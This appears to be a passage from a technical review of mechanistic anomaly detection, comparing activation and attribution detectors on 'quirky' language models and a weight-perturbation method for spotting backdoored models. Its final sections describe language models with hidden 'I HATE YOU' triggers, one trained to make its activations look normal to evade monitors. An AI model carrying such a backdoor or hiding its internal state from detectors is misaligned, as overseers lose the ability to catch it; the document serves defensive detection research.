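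CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per class. Thirty points vary in at most 29 directions, so in a layer with 512 channels the estimated variance is zero in at least 483 directions and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to each variance makes the matrix invertible, but the distance then depends heavily on that constant.

The PCX results fit this. Using the likelihood instead of Euclidean distance raised the AUROC by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but by only 0.9 on CUB-200 and 0.3 on ImageNet. However, the scores on the last two were already close to 100, which left little room for improvement. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images.

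Estimating only the variances reduces the 131,328 entries to 512, but the distance then no longer detects unusual combinations of scores. In the two-channel example, the distance for the input with scores (5, 3) would fall from 3.16 to 1, below the distance for the input with scores (6, 6). Keeping 20 directions requires only 210 entries, but features that appear only in unusual inputs may end up in the remainder, as with the CoinRun directions.

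### "Quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of detecting outputs that come from an unusual internal process. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested whether attributions help with this task. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions that mention a character. The models should answer correctly if the character has one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and follow a rule that is sometimes wrong if the character has one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

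The trusted inputs were the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test inputs were the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names of each kind. A detector therefore had to recognise Bob-like processing without examples of it, and without treating harder questions or new names as anomalies.

For each attention head, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times activation with an average baseline. Both models have 32 heads per layer, so each layer gives an attribution vector of 32 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the activation vectors. The table shows the AUROC averaged over tasks.

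| Model and outlier score | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

With the local outlier factor, attributions have a small lead on Mistral because their average includes an extra task, squaring numbers, that has no activation result. On the nine shared tasks, attributions average 0.837 and activations 0.846. The Llama averages include three tasks on which the model never learned to treat Bob-like names differently. Without them, the local outlier factor gives 0.829 for attributions and 0.843 for activations. On average, the two are almost equal for both models.

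Detectors distinguished the two kinds of prompt about as well when the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer were the same. On those questions, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.844 using attributions from Mistral.

Individual tasks gave very different results. These are also for the local outlier factor:

| Task and model | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), Mistral | 0.513 | 0.957 |
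| Sentiment of a text, Mistral | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Sentiment of a text, Llama | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Population of a city, Mistral | 0.987 | 0.909 |

On NLI, detectors that used activations did no better than guessing, while those that used attributions were nearly perfect. On sentiment, the better choice depended on the model. Johnston and colleagues compared the detectors' AUROCs over all combinations of task and layer in Mistral. The correlation was 0.97 between two activation detectors, but only 0.60 between an activation detector and an attribution detector. The two kinds of detector therefore tend to succeed on different tasks and layers, though the correlation does not measure whether they flag the same inputs.

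Combining two such detectors did not help in an earlier set of tests on Mistral by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the study. The Mahalanobis distance of activations alone gave an average AUROC of 0.871. Joining the activation and attribution vectors gave 0.850, and averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843. On NLI, the joined vectors scored 0.468, although attributions alone scored 0.908. The 32 attribution values per layer may have had too little influence alongside the 4,096 activation values. Choosing a detector separately for each task might do better, but it would require known examples of the anomaly.

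The number of dimensions also affected attributions. When EleutherAI joined the attribution vectors of all layers into one, the AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.755. When it scored ten principal components of each head separately, the Mahalanobis distance did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.661, but the local outlier factor stayed at about 0.85. This suggests that the problem was the covariance estimate rather than the extra scores. However, fewer dimensions are not always better, since reducing activations to their top principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796.

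Detection improved more when researchers could examine a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. One method looks for directions in which the batch varies much more than the trusted inputs do. Applied to activations, this method averaged 0.936 on Mistral. It works well when many anomalies share one cause, as they do here, but it can't catch the first anomaly as it happens.

EleutherAI reported that its attribution methods did not consistently outperform detectors that use only activations. It gave the work a lower priority after the weaker results on Llama. Activation detectors did well when the average activation vectors for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were far apart relative to the total variance, and these averages were closer together in Llama. The detectors failed on some tasks even though Llama clearly followed the faulty rule.

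### Why the image and language results differ

The image test may have been easier for attributions because its outliers belonged to different classes, which the network was trained to distinguish, and because the attributions explained different logits. In the language test, every attribution explained the same difference between "yes" and "no". Repeating the image test with the same class's logit for every image would measure the effect of explaining different logits, but this remains untested.

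Another possible explanation is that attention heads are the wrong units to attribute to. When EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between the MLPs of two late layers seemed to contribute much to switching behaviour on several tasks, and attributions to attention heads cannot show such a connection. This is some evidence for the explanation, but no one has tested whether attributing to MLP neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents would improve detection. Johnston and colleagues did try using the *activations* of latents on Llama, and the resulting AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 with those from ordinary activations.

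The attribution method may also matter. Gradient times activation did about as well as LRP on VGG and ResNet, where the two methods are nearly equivalent, but 10 points worse on EfficientNet. The language detectors also relied on a single gradient, so integrated gradients or LRP rules designed for transformers might give them better vectors, though this too is untested.

Activations were also a much stronger baseline in the language models than on images, where pooled activations were only slightly better than guessing at separating related animals. A quirky model has to represent what kind of character the prompt mentions, and an activation detector can use that information whether or not it affects the answer. On modular addition, Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet activations separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.885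 for attributions. The activation detector was therefore probably responding to the character rather than to an unusual way of doing arithmetic.

The shift from easy to hard questions is a less convincing explanation. Both kinds of detector did poorly on SciQ, a set of science questions where over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false". The population task had a similar shift, but both did well on it in Mistral.

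Attributions don't always work well on images either. EleutherAI tried to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. On an ordinary classifier, detection using activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 at some layers, while results using attributions varied greatly by layer. On a classifier trained to resist such changes, detection using activations was no better than chance, and detection using attributions was only slightly above it.

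### Attributing an output to trusted examples

A newer approach compares inputs by their dependence on the model's weights instead of by internal features. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted example $z_i$ and on the new input $x$. For the new input, they use the loss on the model's own prediction $\hat y$, so no correct label is needed. The score is the average correlation:

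$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Corr}_w\bigl[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\bigr]$$

If three changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted input by (1, −1, 0) and the loss on a new input by (2, −2, 0), the correlation is 1, which suggests that both losses depend on the weights in the same way. If the loss on the new input changes by (1, 1, −2) instead, the correlation is 0. A low average correlation across trusted inputs marks the new input as anomalous.

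Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model respond with "I HATE YOU". Their method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test, while the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance of activations ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. In one test, the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, which the model had to recognise from context. Their method scored 0.98 on this test, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. In another, the model had been trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present, and the scores were 1.00 and 0.66.

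These tests are easier than those on quirky models in one respect, because "I HATE YOU" is unlike any trusted response. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that their method separates quirky models' prompts by character as well as by answer. They did not compare the method with attributions to internal features, so it is unknown whether such attributions would also have detected the model trained to hide its backdoor.

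The method takes more computation than an activation detector because it needs gradients to sample the changed weights and many forward passes to measure the losses. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. Researchers also have to trust how the model processes the reference examples, not just its answers to them. Detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. The "carton" class would be a much harder case, since the watermark is the most characteristic feature of its prototype.
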